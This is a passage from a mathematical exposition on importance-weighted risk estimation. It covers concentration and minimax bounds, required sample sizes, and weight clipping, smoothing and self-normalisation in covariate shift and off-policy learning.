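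R(h) − R̂_w(h) ≤ εV · (3/2 + √(½ ln(1/ε))).

Choosing the constants carefully improves the factor in brackets a little but does not remove the logarithm. The logarithm comes from the middle range of thresholds, where a finite second moment is not quite enough to make the integral of √T(t) converge.

### An exponent of 3/8 and its repair

The theorem in the 2010 paper is simpler to read than this formula. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the class satisfies

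R(h) ≤ R̂_w(h) + 2^(5/4) · √d_2 · (C/n)^(3/8).

The margin shrinks like n^(−3/8), more slowly than the usual n^(−1/2). Shalizi traces this exponent to a simplification in the proof rather than to the unbounded weights. Cortes and colleagues derive a multiple of ε√(1 + ½ ln(1/ε)), then replace this expression with the larger but simpler ε^(3/4). The replacement is valid because 1 + u/2 is at most e^(u/2), with u = ln(1/ε), and 3/4 is the largest exponent that works for all ε up to 1. Since ε is proportional to n^(−1/2) apart from a logarithm, ε^(3/4) is proportional to n^(−3/8), again apart from a logarithm. Cortes and colleagues mention in the 2010 paper that a more precise version converges faster "at the expense of readability".

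Cortes, Greenberg and Mohri (2013), in *Relative Deviation Learning Bounds and Generalization with Unbounded Loss Functions*, kept the logarithm:

R(h) ≤ R̂_w(h) + √d_2 · ε · (½ + √(1 + ½ ln(1/ε))).

This restores the rate n^(−1/2) up to logarithmic factors. For the two-region value d_2 = 10.8, with k = 10 and δ = 0.05, the two margins are:

| n | 2010 margin | 2013 margin |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.34 | 1.16 |
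| 1,000,000 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.055 | 0.022 |

A margin of 0.05 requires about 131 million examples with the earlier formula and about 16 million with the later one. Both formulas are uninformative with 10,000 examples. They are loose partly because C counts the combinations that the class could produce on the worst possible set of inputs. *Relative Deviation Margin Bounds* (Cortes, Mohri and Suresh, 2021) proves bounds for unbounded losses using measures of richness that depend on the actual distribution.

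Cortes and colleagues wrote the 2013 paper mainly to correct and complete the proofs. Vladimir Vapnik had published one-sided versions of these bounds in two books, and Cortes and colleagues concluded that neither proof is valid. In the first, a key inequality does not follow from the assumption given for it. In the second, they could not justify several steps. The proof of the relative deviation bound also had a gap. The argument with the second sample requires that the number of successes in n trials be at least its expected value with probability above 1/4 whenever the chance of success exceeds 1/n. Authors had relied on this fact for years, but Cortes and colleagues knew of no full proof in the machine learning literature before Greenberg and Mohri's in 2013. Earlier statements also divided by √T(t) without ruling out that it was 0.

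The repaired theorem has a version for each order of moment. If the weights have a finite moment of some order above 2, the bound no longer contains the logarithm of 1/ε, but it depends on that higher moment. For two Gaussians of equal width whose means are half a standard deviation apart, with k = 10 and 10,000 examples, switching from order 2 to order 4 lowers the margin from 0.40 to 0.33. In the two-region example, switching from order 2 to order 3 raises the margin from 1.16 to 2.5, because the weight of 100 dominates the third moment.

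The theorem still holds when d_2 is infinite, provided that a moment of some order α between 1 and 2 is finite. The margin then shrinks like n^(−(α−1)/α), ignoring logarithmic factors. For Gaussians with a narrow source, substituting the largest possible α gives a rate of n^(−σ_Q²/σ_P²). In the simulation, σ_Q/σ_P is 0.3, so the rate is n^(−0.09), and halving the margin would take more than 2,000 times as many examples. This fits the flat error curves that Cortes and colleagues observed up to 5,000 points, although an upper bound cannot prove that learning must be slow.

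### Heavy tails and the direction of the error

For one model fixed in advance, none of this machinery is necessary. The exponential argument that removed the term in M from the upper bound on the risk never used a largest weight, only the fact that the weighted loss is never negative. It therefore still gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R(h) ≤ R̂_w(h) + √(2 d_2 ln(1/δ)/n).

Maurer (2003) published a bound of this one-sided kind in *A Bound on the Deviation Probability for Sums of Non-Negative Random Variables*. In *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting*, Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues (2021) prove the same inequality for the weights themselves and call it "more or less standard". They use it to show that the sum of the weights, which is the divisor in self-normalised estimates, rarely falls far below its expected value, n. In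 the two-region example with 10,000 draws, the sum exceeds about 9,200 with probability at least 95%.

For two Gaussians one standard deviation apart, the inequality guarantees a margin of 0.05 with δ = 0.05 from about 6,500 examples, even though M is infinite. The ten-dimensional shift requires 53 million examples for the same guarantee. Extending the inequality to a finite class of models requires only the union bound. For a million models and 10,000 examples in the two-region example, the margin is 0.19, compared with 0.30 when the bound includes the term in M.

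A weighted loss can be at most R(h) below its mean, but it can be any distance above it. Heavy tails still affect underestimates by making d_2 large. For the Gaussian shifted by ten standard deviations, for example, every model's weighted empirical risk is close to 0. But among distributions with the same d_2, a heavier tail does not weaken this guarantee.

For overestimates, a finite d_2 gives a much weaker guarantee. In their 2018 paper, Metelli and colleagues apply Cantelli's inequality, a one-sided relative of Chebyshev's that uses only the variance. It shows that the estimate exceeds the risk by at most √((1 − δ)d_2/(δn)) with probability at least 1 − δ. The margin now grows with 1/√δ, not with the square root of ln(1/δ). For d_2 = 10.8 and n = 10,000, the two directions compare as follows:

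| δ | Margin for underestimates | Margin for overestimates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.080 | 0.14 |
| 0.001 | 0.12 | 1.04 |
| 0.000001 | 0.17 | 33 |

The last column reflects an error that can actually occur. In the example from the discussion of Bernstein's inequality, where a very rare region has weight 10,000, about one sample in a thousand gives an estimate of 1 or more for a model whose risk is 0.001. At δ = 0.001, Cantelli's inequality allows an overestimate of almost exactly this size. A guarantee for the plain weighted average that uses only d_2 can't be much better at this δ.

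The 2013 theorem also has a version for overestimates, but it replaces d_2 with the average squared weighted loss in the sample. In the sample with one point from the rare region, that average is 10,000, and with k = 10 the margin grows to about 35. The bound still holds because the margin grows in the same samples where a huge weight distorts the estimate.

A learner that picks the model with the lowest weighted empirical risk needs a bound on underestimates of risk for every model in the class, but a bound on overestimates only for the best model. The best model does not depend on the sample, so the single-model bound covers it without a union bound. With a million models, 10,000 examples and d_2 = 10.8, the margins are 0.19 for underestimates and 0.14 for overestimates, each with δ = 0.05. With probability at least 90%, the chosen model's risk is within 0.33 of the best model's risk.

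When the aim is to collect rewards, the dangerous error is overestimation rather than underestimation. Metelli and colleagues and Kuzborskij and colleagues study this setting, where a decision rule is judged from records of what another rule did. A user of such a method wants a lower bound on the average reward, and one huge weight on a lucky outcome makes the rule look better than it is. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the weights are exact, one can treat 1 minus the reward as a loss, and the favourable inequality applies again. The expected value of this loss under P is 1 minus the average reward, so an upper bound on the expected loss gives a lower bound on the average reward.

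## How much data any method needs

All the guarantees so far are upper bounds on the error, and upper bounds can be loose. If a theorem requires a million examples, a better proof might show that the weighted average needs fewer, or a different estimator might need fewer. It is also possible that smaller samples don't contain enough information for any estimator to succeed. Lower bounds distinguish these cases by showing how many examples any estimator needs.

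### How badly the weighted average can do

The error is easiest to compute for a model that is wrong on every input. Its weighted empirical risk is the average of the weights, its true risk is 1, and the variance of the estimate is exactly (d_2 − 1)/n. In their 2010 paper, Cortes and colleagues prove that if the hypothesis class contains such a model, then with probability at least 2/41², or about 0.0012, some model's weighted empirical risk misses its true risk by at least

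√((d_2 − 1)/(4n)).

This deviation is half the standard deviation of the estimate for the always-wrong model. The theorem requires a finite M and at least M²/(d_2 − 1) examples, which is about 1,020 in the two-region example. With 10,000 examples, the deviation there is 0.016. The always-wrong model's estimate is off by at least that much in about 64% of samples, so the guaranteed probability of 0.0012 is very conservative.

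The error of the weighted average therefore cannot shrink faster than √(d_2/n) in general. The theorem does not show how the error grows when δ is tiny, and it does not cover other estimators. Self-normalised weights, for example, add up to 1, so the always-wrong model's estimated risk is exactly 1 on any sample.

In their 2025 paper, Metelli and colleagues study both kinds of average at small δ, using an example in which one draw ruins the estimate. The aim is to find the average under P of a quantity f. In a rare region f is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and everywhere else it is 0, so the true average is 0. In a slightly simplified version of their construction, the region has probability

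q = eδ/n under Q and p = √(eδ(d_2 − 1)/n) under P,

where e is about 2.718. The weight in the region is p/q, so the region contributes p²/q = d_2 − 1 to the second moment. The rest contributes almost exactly 1, which gives the second moment the required value d_2.

Most samples miss the region and give the correct answer. But the chance of exactly one draw from the region is nq(1 − q)^(n−1), which is at least δ whenever δ is below 1/e. That draw has weight p/q, and after division by n it moves the estimate to plus or minus

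√((d_2 − 1)/(eδn)).

For d_2 = 10.8, n = 10,000 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the weight is about 190,000 and the estimate is 19 or −19, even though f always lies between −1 and 1. An error of this size matches, up to a constant factor, the margin that Chebyshev's inequality allows. A two-sided guarantee for the plain average that uses only d_2 therefore cannot be much tighter than Chebyshev's.

The region becomes rarer as n grows or δ shrinks, so the example needs new distributions for each n and δ, although the theorem is worded as if one pair worked for every δ. For a fixed pair with finite d_2, the error is approximately Gaussian in large samples by the central limit theorem, so its dependence on a fixed δ approaches √ln(1/δ). In the two-region example, where no weight exceeds 100, Bernstein's inequality guarantees from about 41,000 examples that the error is at most 0.1, except with probability at most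 one in a million. Someone who knew only that d_2 was 10.8 would need at least 361 million examples, because for any smaller sample there is a pair of distributions with that d_2 for which the average errs by 0.1 or more with probability at least one in a million.

Self-normalising reduces the error from a rare draw but does not eliminate it. The other n − 1 points have weights of about 1, so the rare draw makes up (p/q)/(p/q + n − 1) of the total weight. With the same numbers as before, the estimate is 0.95 instead of 19. Metelli and colleagues show that once n exceeds (d_2 − 1)/δ, about 9.8 million here, the self-normalised average can err by at least half the amount given by the formula for the plain average. In that range both errors are of order √(d_2/(δn)).

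### The error that no method can avoid

A minimax bound limits what the best possible method can achieve in its worst case. Metelli and colleagues prove one of order √(d_2 ln(1/δ)/n). Their proof also uses a rare region, but here the error arises when the sample misses that region.

Let region A have probability q under Q and p under P. Suppose f is 0 outside A and either 1 throughout A or −1 throughout A. The average of f under P is then p or −p. If no draw from Q lands in A, the sample looks the same in both cases, so a method has to give the same answer in both. That answer is at least p away from one of the two averages.

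A sample misses A with probability (1 − q)^n. The chances of an error of at least p in the two cases therefore add up to at least (1 − q)^n, and the larger of them is at least half of that. Setting (1 − q)^n equal to 2δ gives q ≈ ln(1/(2δ))/n. Since d_2 is about 1 + p²/q, the unavoidable error is

p ≈ √((d_2 − 1) ln(1/(2δ))/n).

The method can be given P, Q and every weight exactly, so that it lacks only the value of f in A. Draws outside A still carry no information about that value unless an assumption connects f in A to f elsewhere.

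The published theorem has the constant 1/√6 in front of √(d_2 ln(1/δ)/n) and assumes that d_2 is at least 3 and δ is below 1/4. The proof wrongly uses ln(1/(1 − q)) ≥ q to derive a lower limit on q, when only an upper limit follows. Correcting this error reduces the constant to 1/√12 and requires a slightly larger n. The theorem also omits a condition the bound needs, that p is at most 1. No lower bound can exceed 1, because a method that always answers 0 is never wrong by more than 1.

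The table compares the two constructions for d_2 = 10.8 and n = 10,000. Each error occurs with probability at least δ.

| δ | Possible error of the plain average | Error that no method can avoid |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.085 | 0.048 |
| 0.001 | 0.60 | 0.079 |
| 0.000001 | 19 | 0.115 |

When δ is one in a million, 1/δ is a million and ln(1/δ) is 13.8. The sample sizes contain these factors, and the errors contain their square roots, about 1,000 and 3.7. Estimators that shrink the largest weights can reach the minimax rate, so the polynomial dependence on δ is a weakness of the two averages.

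With p = 0.1 and q = 0.001, the construction is the two-region example. It takes about 13,100 draws for the chance of missing A to fall to two in a million, so any method needs that many to keep the error below 0.1 at δ = one in a million. For a loss between 0 and 1, the unavoidable error is half as large, because a model's risk could be 0 or 0.1 depending on whether it fails in A, and a guess of 0.05 is wrong by 0.05 either way.

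The argument also applies to choosing a model. Suppose two models agree outside A and give opposite labels inside it. If the sample contains no points from A, it provides no basis for choosing between them. With 1,000 examples, this happens 37% of the time. So for any learner, there is at least an 18% chance, under one of the two possible labellings of A, of choosing a model whose risk is 0.1 higher than necessary.

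The plain average looks much better when judged by mean squared error, which is at most d_2/n for f between −1 and 1. Metelli and colleagues derive from their theorem that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Mean squared error averages over all samples, so it does not show how large the error is in the worst one in a million. Earlier lower bounds were for mean squared error and applied only to decision rules with a finite number of actions.

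The theorem also covers an infinite d_2. If only the α-th moment of the weights is finite, for some α between 1 and 2, any method's worst-case error shrinks no faster than n^(−(α−1)/α). The 2013 upper bound for unbounded weights has the same rate, apart from logarithms, so its slow rate is not an artefact of the proof. But the worst case is taken over all pairs of distributions that meet this moment condition, and a particular pair, such as two Gaussians of different widths, could be easier.

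### A smaller sample size from the Kullback–Leibler divergence

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) give a seemingly contradictory answer in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*. They show that, under a condition on the weights, roughly exp(KL) draws are both necessary and sufficient, where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln w under P. So exp(KL) is d_1, which is only 148 for the Gaussian shift in ten dimensions, while d_2 is about 22,000.

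Write L for the divergence and suppose that n = exp(L + t) with t positive. For f between −1 and 1, the mean absolute error of the plain average is at most

e^(−t/4) + 2√Pr_P(ln w > L + t/2).

The proof splits the inputs at the weight a = exp(L + t/2). Where the weight is at most a, the second moment of w · f is at most a, so this part has a standard deviation of at most √(a/n), which is e^(−t/4). Inputs with larger weights can add at most twice their probability under P, which is no more than the second term.

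For the lower bound, suppose that n = exp(L − t) and split at a = exp(L − t/2). Because the weights average 1, a draw from Q has a weight above a with probability at most 1/a, so the chance that any of the n draws does is at most n/a = e^(−t/2). If none does, the average contains only weights up to a, and its expected value is at most Pr_P(w ≤ a). If most of the target has weights above a, the average falls far short of 1 even when f is 1 everywhere.

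Both halves are useful only if ln w is close to L for most draws from P. Chatterjee and Diaconis find that this is common in large systems, where ln w is a sum of many small contributions. The table gives L, the standard deviation of ln w under P, and the two candidate sample sizes for several examples.

| Example | L | Spread of ln w | exp(KL) | d_2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target Gaussian 100 times narrower than the source, same centre | 4.1 | 0.7 | 61 | 71 |
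| Two-region example | 0.37 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 10.8 |
| Gaussian shift in 10 dimensions | 5 | 3.2 | 148 | 22,026 |
| 100 coin flips, chance of heads raised from 0.5 to 0.7 | 8.2 | 3.9 | 3,700 | 2.8 million |
| Gaussian shift in 1,000 dimensions | 500 | 32 | e^500 | e^1000 |

In the two-region example the spread is nearly four times L, so the condition fails. The second term of the upper bound stays at 2√0.1, or 0.63, until n reaches about 6,900, because a tenth of the target has weight 100.

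The ten-dimensional shift is an intermediate case. Half of the target's probability lies where the weight exceeds 148, yet 89% of samples of size 148 contain no such point. Self-normalising does not help. Let f be 1 where the weight is at most 1,484 and 0 elsewhere. At least 90% of samples of size 148 contain only points where f is 1, so their self-normalised average is 1, while the true average is 0.77. The upper bound guarantees a mean absolute error of 0.1 only from about 12 billion draws, whereas the variance guarantees this from 2.2 million. Chatterjee and Diaconis note that they did not try to optimise their error bounds.

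In 1,000 dimensions the spread is small compared with L, and the theorem gives a much tighter error bound than the variance does. With n = e^700, a sample size no one could collect, the theorem limits the mean absolute error to 0.056, while the variance of the plain average for f = 1 is about e^300. These results are consistent because the variance comes almost entirely from draws so rare that they hardly affect the mean absolute error.

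The results of Chatterjee and Diaconis and of Metelli and colleagues therefore do not conflict. The exp(KL) theorem bounds the mean absolute error for one pair of distributions whose log weights concentrate. A mean absolute error of 0.056 still allows an error above 1 in up to 5.6% of samples, so it does not guarantee an error of at most 1 at δ = one in a million. The minimax bound is about the error that occurs with probability δ for the worst pair with a given d_2, however its log weights spread.

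Chatterjee and Diaconis state their lower bounds for the plain and self-normalised averages, but the argument with two functions extends them to every method. If n is far below exp(KL) and the log weights concentrate, the sample probably misses a set of inputs that holds nearly all of the target's probability. If f could be either 1 or −1 on that set, no method can determine f's average under the target.

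Sanz-Alonso (2016), in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, argues that d_2 gives the sharper requirement when it is finite and that exp(KL) is useful when d_2 is infinite. His requirement of about d_2 draws covers functions as large as the weight, but a loss between 0 and 1 never gets that large. For bounded functions and self-normalised weights, Sanz-Alonso and Wang (2020), in *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling*, show that a sample much larger than d_2 is sufficient, since the mean squared error is at most 4d_2/n. They also prove that a sample size of order d_2 is necessary along a sequence of increasingly hard problems if the variance of w under P stays below d_2² by a fixed factor.

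That condition applies to w rather than ln w, and it is much stricter. It holds for the narrow target in the table, where the two sample sizes are nearly equal. The variance is about 7.6 times d_2² in the two-region example and about 22,000 times d_2² in the ten-dimensional shift.

### Checking whether a sample is large enough

A user who cannot compute d_2 needs a large enough sample to estimate it as the average squared weight. Sanz-Alonso's proof uses the fact that the sum of the squared weights is at most the square of their sum, so if the weights average about 1, the estimate cannot exceed about n. With 1,000 draws from the ten-dimensional shift and an average weight near 1, the estimate is at most about 1,000, although d_2 is 22,000.

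Chatterjee and Diaconis prove a more general result about stopping when the estimated variance of the average falls below a tolerance. For each tolerance, there is a sample size at which this condition is probably met, whatever P and Q are. Their upper bound on that size is about 10^303 for a tolerance of 0.1, so the theorem matters mainly in principle. But in their simulation with 100 coin flips, the estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small at every sample size up to a million draws and was a misleading measure of the actual error.

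They propose instead to use the largest weight's expected share of the total, and to accept a sample size if this share is below, say, 0.01. Estimating it takes many fresh samples from Q, which is feasible in simulation but rarely with collected data. They also give a case in which the check fails. Q is uniform on a million points, and P puts about half its probability on one of them and spreads the rest evenly over the others. With 1,000 draws, the largest weight makes up about 0.002 of the total on average, so the sample size passes the check, even though 99.9% of such samples miss the point that holds about half of P's probability.

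## Clipping, smoothing and normalising the weights

The plain weighted average fails at small δ because a single draw with a huge weight can make it very inaccurate. The simplest remedy is clipping, which replaces every weight above a threshold τ with τ. Liang, Jiang and Fu (2025), in *New Bounds and Truncation Boundaries for Importance Sampling*, credit the method to Ionides, who proposed it in 2008 as truncated importance sampling. Clipped weights average less than 1, so the estimate is biased, but no weighted loss can exceed τ.

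### Choosing the threshold

Write (w − τ)₊ for the part of a weight above the threshold, which is 0 for smaller weights. For a loss between 0 and 1, clipping lowers the expected estimate by

E_Q[(w − τ)₊ · L] ≤ E_Q[w · 1(w > τ)] ≤ E_Q[w²]/τ = d_2/τ.

The second step holds because w/τ exceeds 1 wherever the indicator is 1. Clipping cannot raise the second moment, so Bernstein's inequality applies with d_2 as before and with τ in place of M. Liang and colleagues use a version whose range term is half the one given earlier. With ℓ = ln(2/δ), the error in either direction is then at most

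√(2d_2ℓ/n) + τℓ/(3n) + d_2/τ

with probability at least 1 − δ. A higher threshold increases the second term and reduces the third. Their sum is smallest at τ = √(3nd_2/ℓ), where the whole margin is 2.57 · √(d_2ℓ/n). This is a subgaussian guarantee: the margin grows with √ln(1/δ), as it would for an average of Gaussian draws. Apart from the constant, it matches the error that no method can avoid.

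The table compares this margin with Chebyshev's inequality for the plain average, for d_2 = 10.8 and n = 10,000.

| δ | Best threshold | Margin with clipping | Margin without clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 296 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| 0.001 | 206 | 0.23 | 1.04 |
| 0.000001 | 149 | 0.32 | 33 |

Clipping gives no improvement at δ = 0.05 but a hundredfold improvement at δ = 10⁻⁶. In the earlier construction, one draw of weight 190,000 moved the estimate to 19. With clipping, that draw moves it by only 0.015. In the two-region example, clipping changes nothing because all three thresholds are above the largest weight, 100. At δ = 0.05, the threshold drops below 100 only for sample sizes under about 1,140.

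The bias bound can be tightened by a factor of four. Since (w − 2τ)² is never negative, w − τ is at most w²/(4τ), so the bias is at most d_2/(4τ). In the two-region example, clipping at 54 lowers the expected estimate by 0.046 for the model that always fails in A. The original bound on this bias is 0.20, and the tighter one is 0.050. The tighter bound halves the best threshold and lowers the constant in the margin from 2.57 to 1.99.

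Before Liang and colleagues, the standard threshold was √(nd_2/ℓ), smaller than theirs by a factor of √3. Its margin has the constant 2.75, so their threshold reduces the margin by only 7% when d_2 is finite. The reduction is larger when the weights have heavier tails. If the moment of order 1.2 is finite but the second is not, the best threshold is about a seventh of the simple one, and its margin is 21% smaller. In either case, the threshold has to grow without limit as n grows for the bias to disappear, but more slowly than n.

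Liang and colleagues tested both thresholds by estimating the mean of one beta distribution, a bell-like curve between 0 and 1, from draws of a much narrower one. With 50,000 draws, the mean squared error over 5,000 runs was about 0.01 for the plain average, 0.0019 for the simple threshold and 0.0008 for the refined one. For these two distributions, the weights have finite moments only below about order 1.21, so the plain average's true mean squared error is infinite, and the 0.01 measured in these runs understates the benefit of clipping. In a milder test on a letter-recognition dataset, they used the recorded choices of a rule that follows a classifier only about half the time to estimate the accuracy of a rule that almost always follows it. With 700 records, the errors were 0.0052 for the plain average, 0.0051 for the simple threshold and 0.0022 for the refined one.

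### Which error clipping removes

When the loss is non-negative, clipping the weights can only lower the estimated risk. Clipping therefore protects against overestimates but makes underestimates worse, and it does so on the rare inputs that the weights were meant to represent.

Suppose the weights in the two-region example are clipped at 10. The model that always fails in A has a risk of 0.1, but its clipped estimate is about 0.01. A model that is right in A and wrong on 5% of everything else has a risk of 0.045, and clipping leaves its estimate at 0.045. A learner that minimises the clipped average therefore picks the first model, even though its true risk is more than twice that of the second.

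A certificate (a guarantee that the risk lies below a stated level) must add the bias back. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the clipped weights have a second moment of 0.91, and the sampling margin is 0.023. Without the bias, the certificate would falsely put the first model's risk below 0.033. The largest possible bias is E_Q[(w − 10)₊] = 0.001 × 90 = 0.09. Calculating it requires the distribution of the weights but no labels. Adding it gives a valid certificate of 0.123.

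The unclipped certificate from the one-sided inequality is the estimate plus 0.080, or about 0.18 for this model, so clipping has made the guarantee tighter. For a model that makes no errors, clipping makes it looser, at 0.113 instead of 0.080. The clipped certificate includes an allowance for errors in nearly all of A, whether or not the model makes them. This allowance adds little slack for a model that does fail there, but it loosens the guarantee for a good model.

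In their 2010 paper, Cortes and colleagues compared plain weights with two alternatives. One sorted the weights into quantiles and replaced each weight with the average of its group. The other capped the largest 1% of the weights, which made the results worse. The two-region example shows how capping so few weights can do this. Only one draw in a thousand has a weight of 100, so the 99th percentile of the weights is 0.9. Capping the top 1% therefore removes the whole correction, and the model that fails in A appears to have a risk of 0.001.

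Averaging within quantiles at least preserves the total weight. If each group holds 1% of a sample of 10,000, the top group contains about ten points from A and ninety others, and each gets a weight of 10.8. The second moment falls from 10.8 to 2.0, but the estimate for the model that fails in A also falls to 0.011, because most of A's weight has moved to the ninety points outside it. Quantile averaging is safer when inputs with similar weights also have similar losses.

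### The power-mean correction

Metelli and colleagues replace the sharp cut by a smooth one. Their corrected weight is a power mean of the original weight and 1:

w_(λ,s) = ((1 − λ)w^s + λ)^(1/s), with λ between 0 and 1.

At λ = 0 this is the plain weight and at λ = 1 it is always 1. The exponent s determines how strongly large weights shrink. For s = −1, the harmonic mean, the formula becomes

w/(1 − λ + λw),

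which rises smoothly towards a ceiling of 1/λ. The proof of their guarantee follows the same steps as for clipping: a bound on the bias, a bound on the variance, then Bernstein's inequality with 1/λ as the range. With λ = √(2 ln(1/δ)/(nd_2)), the error in one direction is at most

(7/3) · √(2d_2 ln(1/δ)/n)

with probability at least 1 − δ. This has the best possible rate, as clipping does, with a somewhat larger constant. With 10,000 examples, d_2 = 10.8 and δ = 0.05, the ceiling is 134. A weight of 100 shrinks to 58, whereas the clipping threshold of 296 would have left it alone.

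Unlike a clipped weight, the corrected weight is differentiable. This is an advantage when the target distribution depends on the model under training, as when a learner adjusts a decision rule by gradient steps. Once a weight passes the clipping threshold, a small change in the rule no longer changes the clipped weight, so that example contributes no gradient. A power-mean weight always changes slightly with the rule, and its gradient stays bounded. In ordinary covariate shift, the weights are fixed before training, so differentiability does not matter.

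Metelli and colleagues also list as an advantage that their correction is unbiased when P equals Q, and they mark clipping as biased in that case. Clipping is biased there only if the threshold is below 1, because every weight equals 1 when P equals Q.

The formula for λ requires d_2. When d_2 can't be computed, Metelli and colleagues instead find λ by solving an equation that uses the corrected weights in the sample. The guarantee then has twice the constant, needs a larger sample and, for s = −1, assumes that the weights have a finite third moment.

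Their main simulation estimates the average of 100 · cos(2πy) under a Gaussian with mean 0.5 and variance 1.9, from draws of a standard Gaussian. The mean absolute errors with 1,000 draws were:

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Plain weights | 5.84 |
| Self-normalised weights | 5.14 |
| Clipping | 4.22 |
| Power mean, λ from the formula | 3.52 |
| Power mean, λ from the sample | 2.06 |

This is weak evidence for the ranking. The cosine oscillates so fast that its average is practically zero under both Gaussians, so ignoring the weights adds practically no bias. An unweighted average of the same 1,000 draws would have an expected error of about 1.8, lower than every entry in the table. The version with λ from the sample did best because it shrank the weights most. The third moment is also infinite for this pair, so the theorem for that version does not apply. In a broader test on 11 classification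 datasets, the power mean with λ from the formula performed about as well as self-normalised weights.

### Dividing by the sum of the weights

A self-normalised estimate divides the weighted sum of the losses by the sum of the weights instead of by n:

Σ w_i L_i / Σ w_i.

The self-normalised estimate always lies between the smallest and largest losses in the sample, however large the weights are. It needs no tuning, and the weights need to be correct only up to a constant factor. The estimate is biased because the same random weights appear in both the numerator and the denominator, but the bias vanishes as n grows.

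For 1,000 draws in the two-region example, the normalised estimate for the model that fails in A is 0 if no points fall in A, 0.10 if one does, 0.18 for two and 0.25 for three. The plain average gives 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Normalising lowers the expected value from 0.100 to 0.092 and the standard deviation from 0.100 to about 0.085.

Normalising works less well for other models, such as the opposite model, which is right in A and wrong everywhere else, with a risk of 0.9. The plain estimate of its risk has a standard deviation of only 0.0009, because no error carries a large weight. The self-normalised estimate is 1 minus that of the first model, so both have a standard deviation of 0.085, more than ninety times as large. Normalising helps when errors fall on large weights or when a model is wrong almost everywhere, but it can make the estimate worse when errors fall on small weights.

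If the weights are fixed, normalising doesn't change which model the learner chooses, because it divides every model's total by the same number. It matters when each model has its own weights. Suppose every decision in a log led to a loss of 1. A decision rule that disagrees with almost all the logged decisions has weights near zero, so its plain estimated loss is also near zero. Its self-normalised estimate is still 1 as long as any weight is positive.

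### Overestimated rewards and pessimism

Much of the recent work on weights comes from learning from logged decisions. A policy is a rule that chooses an action, possibly at random, for each situation, such as which advertisement to show a visitor. The log contains the situations, the actions an earlier policy took and the rewards that followed. To estimate the average reward V of a new policy, we weight each reward by the new policy's probability of the logged action divided by the old policy's.

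When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the dangerous error is overestimating a policy's value, and searching for the highest estimate makes this error more likely. *Importance-Weighted Offline Learning Done Right* (Gabbianelli, Neu and Papini, 2023) points out that a learner can fit its policy to random variation in the sample. *Offline Policy Learning with Weight Clipping and Heaviside Composite Optimization* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) gives a toy example with two policies, in which the learner picks the worse policy 36.5% of the time because the logged data cover the better one well and the worse one poorly.

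The usual answer is pessimism, which Swaminathan and Joachims introduced to this setting in 2015. It subtracts from each estimate V̂(π) a margin B(π) that reflects its uncertainty, and chooses the policy with the highest result. Let π̂ be the chosen policy and π* the best one. If the margins hold in both directions,

V(π̂) ≥ V̂(π̂) − B(π̂) ≥ V̂(π*) − B(π*) ≥ V(π*) − 2B(π*).

The first step uses the lower bound for the chosen policy, the second uses the learner's selection rule, and the third uses the bound for the best policy. The loss from choosing imperfectly depends only on how well the log covers the best policy, so high uncertainty about other policies does not increase it. *Improved Offline Contextual Bandits with Second-Order Bounds* (2025) calls this property single-policy concentrability.

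Gabbianelli and colleagues warn that large pessimistic margins may lead a learner to prefer policies with no observed reward over ones with good but uncertain estimates. Earlier theorems also assumed that the old policy took every action with at least some minimum probability in every situation, which is rarely true. Gabbianelli and colleagues avoid both problems by adding a constant γ to the old policy's probability in the denominator of each weight. Because rewards are non-negative, this always lowers the estimate, which builds pessimism into it. With a million policies, 10,000 records and δ = 0.05, their theorem sets γ to 0.042. For a policy that always takes a given action, the weight drops from 2 to 1.85 if the old policy took that action half the time, and from 1,000 to 23 if it did so once in a thousand.

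### Logarithmic and exponential smoothing

Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues (2024), in *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning*, shrink the product of weight and reward instead. In terms of rewards, their estimate is

V̂_λ = (1/(λn)) · Σ ln(1 + λ w_i r_i).

The logarithm is almost linear for small products, so it barely changes them. With λ = 0.01 and a reward of 1, a weight of 0.9 stays at about 0.9, a weight of 100 becomes 69 and a weight of 10,000 becomes 462. The smoothed weights have no upper bound, but they grow only logarithmically.

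The guarantee has a very short proof. The exponential of λnV̂_λ is the product of the n factors 1 + λw_i r_i. Each factor has expectation 1 + λV, which is at most e^(λV), so the product has an expectation of at most e^(λnV). By Markov's inequality, the product exceeds this value divided by δ with probability at most δ. Taking logarithms gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

V ≥ V̂_λ − ln(1/δ)/(λn).

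The proof uses neither the largest weight nor the second moment. For λ = 0.01, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.030. It is the same for every policy, so the policy with the highest smoothed estimate also has the highest guaranteed reward, and the learner needs no separate penalty. The second moment does affect the bound in the other direction, because smoothing can lower the expected estimate by up to λ · d_2, which is 0.108 when d_2 is 10.8. Choosing λ in proportion to 1/√n again gives a subgaussian error.

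Sakhi and colleagues derive a family of bounds that differ in how many moments of the sample they use, and find the correction that makes each bound tightest. For the bound that uses only the second moment, the best correction is to clip the product of weight and reward at 1/λ. Clipping the weight alone, as most people do, is optimal only when every reward is 0 or 1.

Haddouche and Sakhi (2026), in *Sequential Off-Policy Learning with Logarithmic Smoothing*, tested a version of the method on image datasets that they had turned into decision problems. The policy takes an image and chooses a label. The right label earns a reward of 1 with probability 0.8, and a wrong one with probability 0.2, so no policy can average more than 0.8. The first policy chooses labels at random. They varied how many times the learner could update its policy and collect the next batch with the new one, while keeping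 the total number of records fixed. The table gives the final policy's average reward on MNIST (ten kinds of handwritten digit) and CIFAR-100 (a hundred kinds of object).

| Number of batches | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, adjusted method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.674 | 0.197 | 0.207 |
| 5 | 0.758 | 0.344 | 0.380 |
| 10 | 0.782 | 0.406 | 0.455 |
| 100 | 0.781 | 0.508 | 0.558 |

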